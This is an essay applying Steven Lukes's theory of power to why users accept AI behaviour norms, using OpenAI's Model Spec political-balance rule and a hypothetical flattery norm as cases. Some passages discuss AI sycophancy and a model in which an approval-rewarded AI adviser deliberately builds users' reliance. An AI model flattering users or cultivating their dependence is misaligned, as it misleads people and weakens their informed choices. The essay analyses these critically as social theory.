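# Lukes's third dimension of power and the real interests of people who accept AI value choices

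## Three views of power and the acceptance of AI behaviour norms

In political sociology, the third dimension of power is power that secures people's compliance by shaping what they believe and want, so that they never form a grievance against whoever holds it. In *Power* (2005), an enlarged edition of his 1974 book, the social theorist Steven Lukes holds that power is most effective when it is hardest to observe. He arrived at the third dimension by criticising two earlier accounts, which American political scientists had worked out while arguing about who ran their cities. Each account has its own test for deciding who has power.

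The companies that build AI systems decide how those systems answer, what they refuse, what advice they give and when they take sides. These rules and dispositions are AI behaviour norms. Most users seem to accept them without objecting. Their acceptance can come from approval, habit, ignorance or resignation. If Lukes is right, it may sometimes come from the companies' power.

### Who writes the norms

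OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out its norms in a public document, the Model Spec, and issued the current version on 29 October 2026. In the post announcing it, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company rearranges its guidance under five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and transparent, help people to choose and act for themselves, and take care in what they do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says that it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers, the firms and programmers who build products on the models, steer their applications within those boundaries, and users steer the model's work in the room that remains.

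OpenAI also ranks instructions for cases where they clash. In September 2025 the company settled on the order Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline, and nobody can override a root-level rule (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared the October 2026 Model Spec with the previous version and found this order unchanged in substance. The Spec remains the only source of root-level instructions. Users can set aside a user-level principle by saying so, and the model may drop a guideline on weaker cues.

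Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its counterpart a constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes it as a written set of principles that guide the model's behaviour and make the values behind it easier to see. Each company writes the text for the models it trains, but thezvi contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

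Published norms are aims, and CNA reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI also changes some norms outside the Spec. In January 2026 it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user types anything. Users could still choose another tone from a settings menu.

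One norm serves as the example from here on. In one of the new Spec's illustrations that thezvi reprints, a user who once told ChatGPT "I'm a committed Democrat" later asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. In the answer OpenAI marks as good, the model says that supporters see the decision as restoring judicial responsibility and critics see it as weakening expert regulation. In the answer OpenAI marks as bad, the model opens by blaming the court's conservative majority. Users and developers may ask outright for a particular point of view, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person would like to hear.

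Few users are likely to question this balance norm, because a two-sided answer does not look much like the product of a rule and users have no other version to compare it with. Yet OpenAI, through its document and training, influences which questions get two sides, whose positions count as the sides, and how much a user must say before the model departs from the pattern.

### Dahl: who wins open disputes

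Two widely read books of the 1950s argued that a few people dominated American society. C. Wright Mills wrote of men whose positions let them make decisions with major consequences for everyone else, and Floyd Hunter reported that a small circle controlled policy in a city of half a million people. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in 1958 that neither had examined a series of specific cases. He argued that to show that an elite rules, a researcher must identify a well-defined group, examine a fair sample of key political decisions on which its preferences conflict with those of others, and find that its preferences regularly win.

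Dahl applied the method to New Haven, Connecticut. For decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations, he recorded who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed someone else's, and who had seen a proposal fail, then added up the successes and defeats. Different groups won in different areas, so he and his colleagues concluded that no single elite ran the city. On this view, power is A's success in getting B to do something that B would not otherwise do, and interests are the policy preferences that people reveal by taking part in politics. Dahl's ally Nelson Polsby rejected any deeper notion of interests. He argued that if analysts could assign "real" interests to a class, they could attribute any disagreement to false consciousness, meaning that people were misled about their own interests, and no evidence could refute the analysts.

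To apply Dahl's method to AI norms, a researcher would list disputes over the Model Spec and count whose proposals were adopted. The count would include some successes for outsiders. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Spec, and reports that the company adopted changes where they disagreed. The count would also include defeats. The blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI deleted whole sections on loving humanity and being curious and described this as retiring style guidance, though one blogger's complaint after the fact is very different from two groups clashing over a key issue. He agrees with the company on the balance norm, writing that stating a party loyalty is not an implicit request for biased coverage.

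Dahl's method detects no power in the case of the balance norm because there is no dispute to examine. Lukes points out that this result comes from the method, not from Dahl's definition of power, which requires only that A affect what B does. At one point in his New Haven study, Dahl even counts a person as influential for starting a policy that nobody opposes. By that looser measure, OpenAI also counts as influential on the balance norm, since it wrote the rule and met no resistance.

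### Bachrach and Baratz: who keeps issues off the agenda

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz agreed that winning a dispute shows power, but argued in the 1960s that power has a second face, which Dahl's method leaves out. In their view, a person or group also has power to the extent that it creates or reinforces barriers to airing conflicts in public. They took the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed that every organisation brings some conflicts into politics and leaves others out. The bias consists of the prevailing values, rituals and procedures that regularly benefit some people at the expense of others. Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision" for a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests. Such a decision may stifle a demand before anyone voices it, stop it before it reaches the people who could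 act on it, or wreck it when officials carry it out.

For Bachrach and Baratz, the researcher looks for grievances as well as open disputes, including grievances that never became a public issue. Anyone who keeps such grievances from being heard has power, even without intending the exclusion or knowing of the people excluded. If the researcher finds no grievances, he must presume a consensus. Bachrach and Baratz thought only a philosopher might make progress on whether a universal consensus was genuine.

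This kind of search reveals more about the balance norm than Dahl's does. In any one conversation, a user can ask for a partisan answer and get it. The settings menu offers choices of tone, warmth and emoji use. By OpenAI's account, its survey asked how its models should behave and compared the replies with a document the company had already written. All of these channels presuppose OpenAI's authorship. A user who believes that a private company should have no say in what counts as a balanced account of a court ruling can say so in public, but she cannot change who decides by typing an instruction, because her instructions rank below the Spec.

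To establish that this is power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, one would have to find such people and show that they lack a hearing. OpenAI writes that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and it invites comment on the Spec, so the matter is at least partly on the agenda.

Bachrach and Baratz's list of the ways A can secure B's compliance also helps to distinguish two kinds of user. In a relation of authority, B complies because he finds A's command reasonable by his own values. In manipulation, B complies without recognising the source or the exact nature of the demand. A user who has read the Spec and approves of the balance norm is in something like a relation of authority. One who has never heard of the Spec, and takes the two-sided answer for the plain facts, is closer to being manipulated. The fit is loose, since the rule binds the model and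 places no direct demand on the user, but the same conversation can fall under either description depending on what the user knows and approves of.

### Lukes: who shapes wants

Lukes thought that Bachrach and Baratz had gone further than Dahl but not far enough, and he made three objections. First, they treated every exclusion of an issue from politics as a decision, although the socially patterned behaviour of groups and the practices of institutions can keep an issue out without anybody choosing to. Second, they tied power to observable conflict, although their own categories of manipulation and authority may involve none. Third, they assumed that people who feel no grievance have no interests that power could harm.

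Lukes's own account starts from the last of these points. A can exercise power over B by getting B to do what he does not want to do, but also by influencing, shaping or determining what B wants. This can happen through control of information, through the mass media and through ordinary upbringing, without anything as total as the society of *Brave New World*. Lukes calls the prevention of grievances the "most insidious exercise of power". He argues that people subject to it may accept their place in the existing order for any of three reasons. They may be unable to picture a different arrangement, they may take the present one for a fact of nature that nobody could alter, or they may prize it as God's will and a good thing.

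Any of these could explain why someone accepts the balance norm. One user has only met assistants that answer this way and cannot picture another default. Another assumes that this is how computers talk about politics. A third knows that it is a rule and thinks it a good one. Her case is the hardest to judge, since people who see an arrangement as beneficial are sometimes right. Lukes's third dimension of power covers her case only if power produced her belief and the arrangement works against her interests.

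The result is a latent conflict, which Lukes defines as a contradiction between the interests of those who exercise power and the real interests of the people they exclude, who may not express those interests or even be aware of them. There are competing accounts of "real interests", but for now it is enough that they can differ from what a person currently says she wants. OpenAI draws a related distinction in a passage of the Spec that thezvi quotes. It asks the model to consider how a user might respond after more information or thought, but forbids it to treat its prediction of that response as a choice the user has already made.

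It is easy to imagine a latent conflict over the balance norm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, listed three things the company needed to do, one of which was to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. Even-handed answers about politics plausibly help with that, because they give neither party much to attack. But when one side's factual claim is much weaker, a user may have an interest in learning so. If the company's caution keeps her from learning this and she never feels the lack, her interest conflicts with the company's even though nobody complains.

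On a kinder reading of the same norm, an answer that ignores her party loyalty protects her from sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them more than accuracy or their good warrants. An outsider cannot tell from her contentment which reading is correct. Lukes maintains that claims about unexpressed interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution policy in Gary, Indiana, is a leading example of how Lukes thinks a researcher can test such claims.

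In the preface to the book's latest republication, which appeared in Circus Bazaar, Lukes deliberately refrains from judging what AI means for the study of power, remarking only that it empowers people with the expertise to use it over people who lack it. He does insist that social power belongs to individual or collective agents, not to machines or algorithms. On this view, the power in question here would be OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A model that gives two sides of a court case has no stake in the matter, and responsibility lies with the people who trained it to answer that way.

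### What Lukes corrected in 2005

In 1974 Lukes defined the exercise of power as affecting someone contrary to that person's interests. Thirty years later he called this definition a mistake and identified another inadequacy in the original discussion. All his revisions change what a critic of AI norms has to show.

Lukes now says that power is a capacity that people may hold without ever exercising it. OpenAI therefore has power over the balance norm even if it has never bent the norm to its advantage. It can revise the default for every user whenever it chooses, and it has that ability even in years when it leaves the text alone. In Circus Bazaar, Lukes connects this view with the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which freedom means not depending on another's uncontrolled will, even a kind one.

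People can also have power over others by serving their interests. Domination, the subject of Lukes's 1974 book, is only one kind of power. Showing that OpenAI shaped what users expect from a political answer would therefore show that the company has power over them, but not whether they are worse off, since users could benefit from that influence and still be subject to the company's power.

The original account also dealt with pairs, an A and a B, each with a single set of interests. Lukes came to think this too simple, since everyone has many interests of different kinds and they conflict. The user who asks about the Supreme Court is a voter who needs accurate beliefs, a partisan who enjoys having their views confirmed, and someone who needs a quick answer before work. A norm can serve one of these interests and harm another. There are also more than two parties. Many people use OpenAI's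 models through a developer's product, and the developer may ask for a slant that neither OpenAI nor the user would have chosen. So a critic who says that the balance norm is against "the user's interests" has to say which interests, and why they should outweigh the rest.

### Acceptance and rightful authority

People's acceptance of a norm is a fact about their behaviour. Rightful authority is a justified claim to decide for others, and a body may lack it even if everyone obeys or approves. For example, Dahl wrote that New Haven's patrician elite in the early nineteenth century shared with the populace a sense that its claim to govern was legitimate, a remark Lukes quotes as a description of shaped consent. The populace's belief helps explain why the patricians ruled with so little trouble, but it does not by itself settle whether they had any right to rule.

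Some theorists build consent into the definition of power. Talcott Parsons reserved the word for the use of legitimate authority in pursuit of collective goals, and Hannah Arendt traced the power of institutions to the people's support. Lukes objects that such definitions exclude coercion, exploitation and manipulation before any inquiry has started. A similar problem would arise if an AI company treated its users' approval as all the authority it needed to write the norms, because the approval of users who had been misled would count as much as that of users who had thought it through.

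In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and its survey was one attempt to involve the public. When the company reports that over 1,000 people largely agreed with the Spec, readers will naturally count this in favour of its decisions. How much it counts depends on how people came to agree. In the preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes notes that people under domination may feel none of the resentment it would justify, because they see the domination as legitimate.

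The question is whether acceptance still counts towards a company's right to set AI behaviour norms if the company helped to produce it. Rejecting all acceptance that others have shaped would exclude too much, since parents, schools and newspapers shape nearly everything that anyone accepts. But if such acceptance always counted, any sufficiently persuasive company could give itself the right to set norms. Surveying more people would not settle the question, because a person whose agreement is her own and a person who learned to agree by using the product would give the same answer.

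## What must be shown before silence counts as an effect of power

When a user never objects to the balance norm, an observer has no dispute or grievance to study. Lukes thinks the observer can still look for power, but he sets a demanding standard. Anyone who claims that A exercised power over B, including Dahl in his claims about New Haven, is claiming both that A acted or failed to act in a certain way and that B did what B would not otherwise have done. Lukes uses "do" broadly enough to include thinking, wanting and feeling.

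A critic who alleges domination through the third dimension of power has to establish who holds the power, whom it affects, and how the power-holder keeps those people from thinking or acting differently. She also has to establish what they would have thought, wanted or done if the power had not operated, because otherwise she has found only that they are content. Finally, she has to identify an interest of theirs that suffers. If she fails only on this last point, she may still have found power, since Lukes accepted in 2005 that power over people can benefit them.

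When A and B openly disagree and A wins, we know what B wanted and can infer what B would otherwise have done. When nobody objects, a critic needs indirect grounds for that inference, and two defenders of Dahl's approach, Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, doubted that she could have any. Polsby pointed out that infinitely many things fail to happen in any city, and that an outsider who picks out the important ones is likely to prejudice the results. Wolfinger imagined a researcher with a theory of how people would behave if left to themselves. If they behave differently, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which. Lukes replied that power may exist even where it is difficult to prove. He also thought that a good study could overcome the difficulty, and he offered Crenson's as an example.

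### Operative and effective power

Dahl's formula, that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do, covers two situations that Lukes separates. Suppose that A and a second person act at once, and either alone would be enough to change B's course. B changes course, but neither of them made the difference. Lukes calls this the operative exercise of power. In the effective exercise of power, B would have carried on as before without A's intervention. Lukes adds that an effective exercise is successful only if B changes in the way A wanted. If even-handed answers led users to distrust everything a chatbot tells them about politics, OpenAI would have affected them without getting what it wanted.

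AI behaviour norms probably produce many operative cases. Many people learned from newspapers and broadcasters to regard a two-sided report as a fair one. If that was enough to make them accept the balance norm, OpenAI's default is at most a second sufficient cause. The same holds if several developers adopt similar defaults. Each can truthfully say that its users would have accepted the norm anyway, but on Lukes's account this does not show that it exercised no power over them.

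The critic must also decide what to treat as background. Lukes measures A's effect against a "normally ongoing situation". If the habits people took from journalism belong to that situation, OpenAI changed nothing by fitting in with them. If the critic sees those habits as the work of powerful publishers, then OpenAI and the publishers are both sustaining the same belief. Both descriptions fit the same facts about users. Lukes sets aside the problem of identifying an operative exercise of power, so he gives a critic of AI norms little help with this choice.

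A mathematical model can avoid the problem by stipulating the baseline. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who consults an AI adviser that can only talk. At each step the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The next state of the world therefore comes from the mixture (1 − ε)T₀ + εD, where T₀ describes the person's default behaviour and D the behaviour the advice directs. Oberman defines the adviser's power as the greatest distance it can put between the resulting course of events and the one that T₀ alone would produce. The model specifies T₀, the relevant counterfactual, so this distance can be calculated. Nobody knows T₀ for the users of ChatGPT, so a researcher has to estimate it by comparing people who live under the alleged power with people who do not.

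### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson made such a comparison in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He asked why many American towns and cities had failed to make dirty air a political issue. He first showed that differences in pollution and population make-up could not fully explain it. He then studied two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did nothing until 1962.

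As Lukes retells the study, the main difference between the towns was who employed the residents. US Steel had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity, and a strong party organisation ran the town's politics. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party. For years, US Steel kept air pollution from becoming an issue in Gary without entering politics, because people anticipated how it would react. When activists approached its executives, they nodded sympathetically, agreed that air pollution was terrible and did nothing either way. One activist later wished there had been a fight, since that might have achieved something. The threat of federal or state action finally forced the issue, and even then the company influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action.

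Crenson then analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Where industry had a reputation for power, the pollution issue tended not to flourish, and industry's silence also reduced the issue's chances. A strong party usually held the issue back too, because clean air yields few of the specific benefits that party machines trade in. But in a city where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances because it could use the issue to bargain with industry. Crenson explained much of the pattern by noting that industry bears the cost of pollution control and fights it hard, while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone else. Issues also crowded each other out, and cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore air pollution.

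The study supplies all five parts of the claim. US Steel held the power, the residents of Gary bore its effects, and the company's reputation and evasiveness were the mechanism. East Chicago provides the counterfactual, and the harmed interest is the residents' interest in not being poisoned. But the study is weaker evidence for the third dimension than this suggests. Lukes places it on the border between the second and third dimensions, and says that a fuller explanation would need other factors. Gary had activists who knew what they wanted and could not get the company to take a position. Crenson argues that local institutions can control what people choose to care about, but a thirteen-year delay in passing an ordinance is better evidence that a demand failed to spread than that US Steel changed what residents wanted.

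*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses a rival reading by the political scientist Keith Dowding. Residents of Gary may have felt that clean-air policies would cost them jobs, so their silence could have been a trade they made knowingly. Lukes's argument does assume that controls need not have meant unemployment. Dowding thinks the residents still had an interest in having both clean air and jobs, but could get both only if every American city adopted controls or, if foreign steel then undercut American steel, every country did. On this reading, the main obstacle is getting many places to act together, and US Steel matters less. Lukes and Haglund accept that people can lack opportunities in this way, but insist that power can also explain why they lack them.

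### Testing two AI norms against the Gary case

Lukes gives three reasons why Gary is an easier case than most. Hardly anyone would dispute that the residents had an interest in clean air. It is more than plausible that they would have preferred it, given the choice and fuller information. And Crenson had comparative data showing that similar people chose clean air where the alleged power was weaker or absent.

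The balance norm does badly on each count. A user's interest in hearing which party's claim is weaker competes with her interest in not being flattered, and reasonable people will rank these differently. There is also no single alternative that informed users would plausibly choose, since some would want the model to reach a verdict, others would want their own side's view, and many would keep the default. A user who wants a partisan answer can already get one by asking, whereas no resident of Gary could get cleaner air that way. There is also no equivalent of East Chicago, because OpenAI's survey did not compare similar people who had grown used to different norms. Lukes accepts other kinds of indirect evidence, such as how people behave when power weakens, but the claim of domination starts with much weaker support for this norm than for Gary.

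A norm of flattery comes closer. Suppose a developer trains its model to give answers that users rate highly, and the model learns to validate whatever they tell it. Few people would deny that they have an interest in hearing when their business plan is bad or their version of a quarrel is one-sided, and people who knew the praise was automatic would plausibly want less of it. Even so, someone who wants comfort for an evening may sensibly prefer kindness to accuracy.

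The available evidence on that last point can be read in two ways. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with AI systems and found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater potential to disempower them. A follower of Lukes might say that people have come to like what weakens them. A follower of Dahl might say that people simply like it, and that the hypothesis about their informed choice is false. This is Wolfinger's dilemma again, and approval ratings cannot resolve it, because they record what people liked in a conversation they had, not what the same people would have wanted if they had never used the product. Sharma and colleagues write only that the result may suggest a tension between short-term preferences and long-term empowerment.

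Finding a mechanism that could shape people's wants is easier than showing what they would have wanted without it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports research in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. But a company that can shape people's wants may not have shaped the particular want that keeps them quiet about a norm.

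### Inaction, ignorance and groups

Even if a critic can show that someone shaped users' acceptance, she still has to say who. Lukes identifies three complications when power works without open conflict: the power-holder may do nothing, may not know what it is doing, and may be a group.

US Steel's evasiveness is the model case of inaction. The company did not act and the issue did not appear, which Lukes calls a "double non-event". He argues that a failure to act can have definite consequences if acting was a real possibility and would have led to a different result. Lukes and Haglund add a baseline of expectation, under which an omission counts as power only if the missing act was feasible and the agent could be responsible for leaving it undone. This partly answers Polsby, because it rules out most of the infinitely many things a company does not do. The Model Spec is a baseline that OpenAI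 set for itself. If OpenAI left open a gap between the Spec and its models' behaviour that it could close, a critic could call that an omission without bringing in an outside standard. OpenAI has also not handed the political norms to an independent body, but it never promised to, so a critic would have to argue that it should.

As for ignorance, Lukes distinguishes agents who misunderstand their own motives, agents who do not see how others interpret them, and agents who do not know the consequences of their actions. He finds it seriously difficult to attribute power only when the agent could not have known the consequences. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists and managers believe the drug is safe, because they could have found out that it was not. Cigarette firms did not exercise this kind of power before anyone supposed that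 smoking might be harmful.

On this test, a developer's excuse of ignorance gets weaker as research accumulates. Sharma and colleagues have shown that researchers can look for disempowerment in real conversations, so a company with access to its users' conversations and the staff to study them could do the same. In Oberman's model, an adviser rewarded for the user's approval in each round gains by building up the user's reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough to make the effort worthwhile. In his worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. A company that made its sessions slightly longer could cross such a threshold without intending to, but because it could have calculated the effect, Lukes would count the result as an exercise of its power. The argument depends on how closely the model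 resembles a real product, and Oberman describes his equation for how reliance grows as a deliberate caricature.

For Lukes, a group exercises power only if its members could have combined or organised to act differently. He and the political scientist Clarissa Hayward debate where power ends and social structure begins in *Nobody to Shoot?*, using the lack of decent housing for poor and black residents of older American cities. A landlord who discriminates has power over would-be tenants, and so does an official who could change the zoning rules and does not. Thousands of families also made the housing worse by moving to the suburbs, each for their own reasons, without coordinating or intending that result. Lukes attributes that part of the outcome to structure.

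Hayward objects that people made these structures and people can change them, so a theory that reserves the word "power" for identifiable agents neglects some of the constraints most worth removing. Lukes answers that reformers can attack a structure without calling it powerful. He also wants to stop powerful agents from escaping responsibility by "blaming the system". In the same exchange he concedes that people who did not cause an injustice but can help remedy it are to that extent responsible, and therefore powerful, a concession that matters for AI companies.

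### Developers, deployers, raters and users

Developers are the clearest candidates, since they write the norms and can revise them. OpenAI might argue that competition leaves it no choice, because a company whose assistant displeases people will lose them to a rival. Lukes would accept this argument if it were true, because an agent who cannot act otherwise has no power. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and have written noticeably different norms, so competition evidently leaves them some room. A company might still find it costly to give up flattery alone, much as Gary might have found it costly to clean its air alone. The developers together could then hold a power that none of them holds separately, provided they could agree on a common rule.

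Firms that deploy models in their own products have a narrower power. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) traces the concentration of power to companies' ability to control the outputs of models that other firms build into their products. A deployer takes on norms it did not write and can alter them only within the developer's limits, but it chooses which model to buy, what instructions to add and how people will encounter the model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that responsibility covers the design of the interactions through which people form preferences, as well as the outcomes. On that view, a firm that builds a study assistant and instructs it to praise every essay is responsible for what pupils come to expect from criticism, even though another company trained the model. The firm could also have discovered this effect by testing its product.

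The people who rate a model's answers during training also influence it, because the developer uses their ratings to steer it towards the answers the raters prefer. Hannah Kirk of the Oxford Internet Institute and her co-authors, who speak of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", report that in earlier practice developers typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines from a small number of developers and researchers. A taste for a confident tone shared by so few raters could therefore affect the answers that millions of people read. But raters work to instructions, and an employer can discard their ratings or replace them. They are also badly placed to learn the consequences of their choices, since they do not see what readers later come to believe. By Lukes's standards, raters have some power where the guidelines leave them discretion, but whoever wrote the guidelines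 has the power over anything the guidelines settle.

Users themselves may be the hardest case. If developers train on users' approval, users collectively push models towards flattery, and each new user meets a norm that earlier users helped to produce. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes a group, such as Meta, which has an internal structure such as rules for membership or decisions, from an aggregate, such as Facebook's users, which has none. Lazar allows that an aggregate can have power over others, but Lukes would more likely describe millions of separate ratings as structure, because nobody organises them and no user could change the result alone. His concession to Hayward then directs attention back to the developer, which did not create people's fondness for praise but decides how much weight their ratings get.

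### Whether the AI system holds power itself

In the preface that Circus Bazaar published, Lukes leaves AI's effects on power aside because he thinks nobody can speak confidently about them while they are still happening. He restricts power to human agents because we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power advances their interests. To argue that AI models are not agents of this kind, he relies on Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who regard large AI models as a social and cultural technology comparable to print, libraries or markets. On their account, these models reorganise information that people have produced, but have no conception of truth and falsity and cannot form new goals and act on them. Lukes adds that the models cannot judge independently what is moral rather than merely customary. Readers who doubt this description of current systems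 will have less reason to accept his conclusion.

Lazar also defines power as a relation between agents, but he thinks an AI system may exercise power itself, rather than serve as a tool of the people who installed it, if it learns its behaviour instead of following pre-programmed rules and operates at a speed and scale beyond its makers' effective control. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Lazar regards these conditions as quite different from those for moral agency, sentience or consciousness. He considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users.

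The two accounts mostly agree about the balance norm, because effective control lies with OpenAI. They differ where the model's behaviour departs from the Spec. Lazar can attribute the effects of that behaviour to the system, whereas Lukes would look to the people who released it and ask whether they could have known how it would behave. Lukes's approach is more useful for judging a norm that a company writes, publishes and revises, because it identifies someone who can change the norm.

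Other writers apply Lukes's scheme to AI or depart from his restriction to human agents:

- *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) counts AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and people. It finds AI's power most obvious in two areas, the selection of what serves as fact and the interpretation of those facts. Both are close to Lukes's third dimension, but the model and its developer then hold power over the same answer, and the critic has to divide responsibility between them.
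- Bahrami (2025), in *AIgemony*, uses Lukes's three faces and takes a middle position. AI is not an agent, but it has an "agential quality" that comes partly from how people use it and partly from the relative autonomy of its algorithms. Influential actors exploit it to spread narratives that serve them. Bahrami also argues that this form of dominance is unstable and does not automatically benefit the ruling elite, which loosens Lukes's link between power and the interests of the powerful.
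- Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, add a fourth face of power to the familiar three. AI systems forecast what is likely to happen and act on the forecast before anyone makes a visible decision, as when a hospital's software ranks which patients appear to be at high risk. This looks less like a new face than like a fast and automatic version of agenda control. Tumin and Edelmann describe the systems themselves as exercising influence, yet they also want to know who set the objectives, chose the data and fixed the thresholds, and the answers will usually be people.
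- *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes three levels of AI power that map "roughly" onto Lukes's view: the displacement of everyday decisions, influence over the direction in which societies develop, and threats to humanity's existence. The fit is very rough. Lukes's dimensions differ in how visible power is, whereas these levels differ in how much is at stake, and an AI system could threaten humanity without shaping what anyone wants.

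Oberman's model is the most exact of these treatments, and it places power with the adviser. It covers only how much of the advice a person follows. Oberman leaves for future work the question of how a person's wants change, which is the part of Lukes's theory that bears most directly on the acceptance of AI norms.

### Power or luck

Even a critic who has identified the right company may overestimate its power, because people may simply like what happens to suit it. This objection relies on a distinction between power and luck that the political theorist Brian Barry developed and Lukes and Haglund set out. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you try. An actor has more power the wider the range of others' unfavourable preferences against which it would still be decisive. If Mexico's interests coincide with those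 of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a typical user would accept even-handed political answers with probability 0.8 if OpenAI did nothing to encourage acceptance, and 0.9 if it tried. OpenAI's luck is then 0.8 and its decisiveness 0.1. To judge its power, we would need to know what would happen if most users disliked even-handed answers. OpenAI could keep the default whatever they thought, so it has power over the default. It is uncertain whether OpenAI could also get them to accept the default, and a critic who claims that OpenAI shaped users' acceptance has to show that it could.

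Dowding extends Barry's idea to groups. He argues that some groups are systematically lucky because the way society is arranged gives them what they want without their having to act. His main example is capitalists in a competitive party system, where politicians who want to win the next election will not attempt a socialist economy. He warns against the "blame fallacy", the belief that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. An AI company could be systematically lucky if journalism, schooling and office manners had already taught its users to like the style of answer that protects the company from criticism.

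Lukes and Haglund make three main replies. First, capitalists constrain governments by doing ordinary business, and such power needs no deliberate manipulation. Second, when outcomes repeatedly match a group's interests, calling this "luck" describes the match without explaining it. Third, looking only at the present leaves out how people came to want what they want. They cite John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian mining district, where mine-owners first defeated the miners in open conflict, then controlled the agenda, and eventually could count on the miners' compliance.

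The first reply applies well to AI companies, which may influence expectations just by answering questions at scale. Gaventa's history is a poor fit, because ChatGPT's users have not fought OpenAI over the balance norm, lost and given up. Their silence therefore cannot be a legacy of defeat. Lukes and Haglund themselves reject the "paranoid fallacy" that the powerful are behind every undesirable state of affairs, and they say an analyst must show that power is present and affects the outcome.

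The order of events can help distinguish power from luck. If people already enjoyed agreement and praise before they used chatbots, a developer whose flattering product appeals to them is lucky to that extent. If their appetite for flattery grew with use, luck explains less, though the heaviest users may be people who already wanted it most. Luck does not settle whether the developer is responsible. It may have done nothing to create a taste that benefits its business. But if it could have found out that the taste harms its users, and could have trained the model differently, leaving the model unchanged is an omission of the kind Crenson found in Gary.

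## Why people may be silent about AI norms

People do object to some AI norms. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT, and critics of the decision included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, in *Fortune*). He compared the policy to R-rated films, with precautions for younger users and leeway for adults. Dahl could have used his method to study this dispute, or users' protests over GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.

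The balance norm is harder to argue about because it is harder to notice than a factual error. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, including 6% who said this happened very often and 13% quite often. But a user who complains about a false date is complaining about a malfunction, not a norm. OpenAI writes that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, but a user who has never heard of its Model Spec lacks that help.

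So the silence that needs explaining mostly concerns norms that people meet without recognising them as norms.

### Tilly's list

In 1991 the sociologist Charles Tilly asked why subordinates comply, rather than resist all along the way, if domination so consistently hurts their interests. He offered six answers, and "all of the above" as a seventh. Lukes uses the list to show where the third dimension of power fits among these answers. The table applies each answer to someone who uses ChatGPT and never objects to the balance norm.

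| Tilly's answer | The silent user | What keeps her silent |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinates resist covertly | She words her prompts to get round the norm and grumbles to friends | Nothing, since she is silent only in public |
| They get enough in return | She dislikes the norm but finds the answers useful | A trade she makes knowingly |
| They pursue other ends, such as esteem or identity | She needs the tool to look competent at work | Another of her own interests |
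| Mystification, repression or a lack of alternative ideas hides their true interests | She takes the two-sided answer for the plain facts | Possibly the third dimension of power |
| Force and inertia hold them in place | Her employer requires the tool, or she never changes a default | Coercion or habit |
| Resistance costs too much | She would like a different rule but has no time to campaign for one | Lack of resources |

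Lukes accepts the seventh answer, adding that the other six overlap and that there may be more. He thinks a fair return is a major part of why any social and economic system lasts. He draws on the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argues that workers consent to capitalism when they act as if they could improve their material conditions within it. Their consent ends if the bargain becomes bad enough. Przeworski thinks that a few individuals can be mistaken about their interests, but that mass delusions cannot last. If he is right, the large number of contented chatbot users is evidence that the norms serve them tolerably well. But his argument works best for losses that people feel, such as a fall in wages, and few users would feel the loss of a verdict they never saw.

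Only Tilly's fourth answer describes the third dimension, and it also covers other causes of silence. Repression can silence people who know exactly what they want. People may also lack an alternative idea because nobody has thought of one, without any power-holder being involved.

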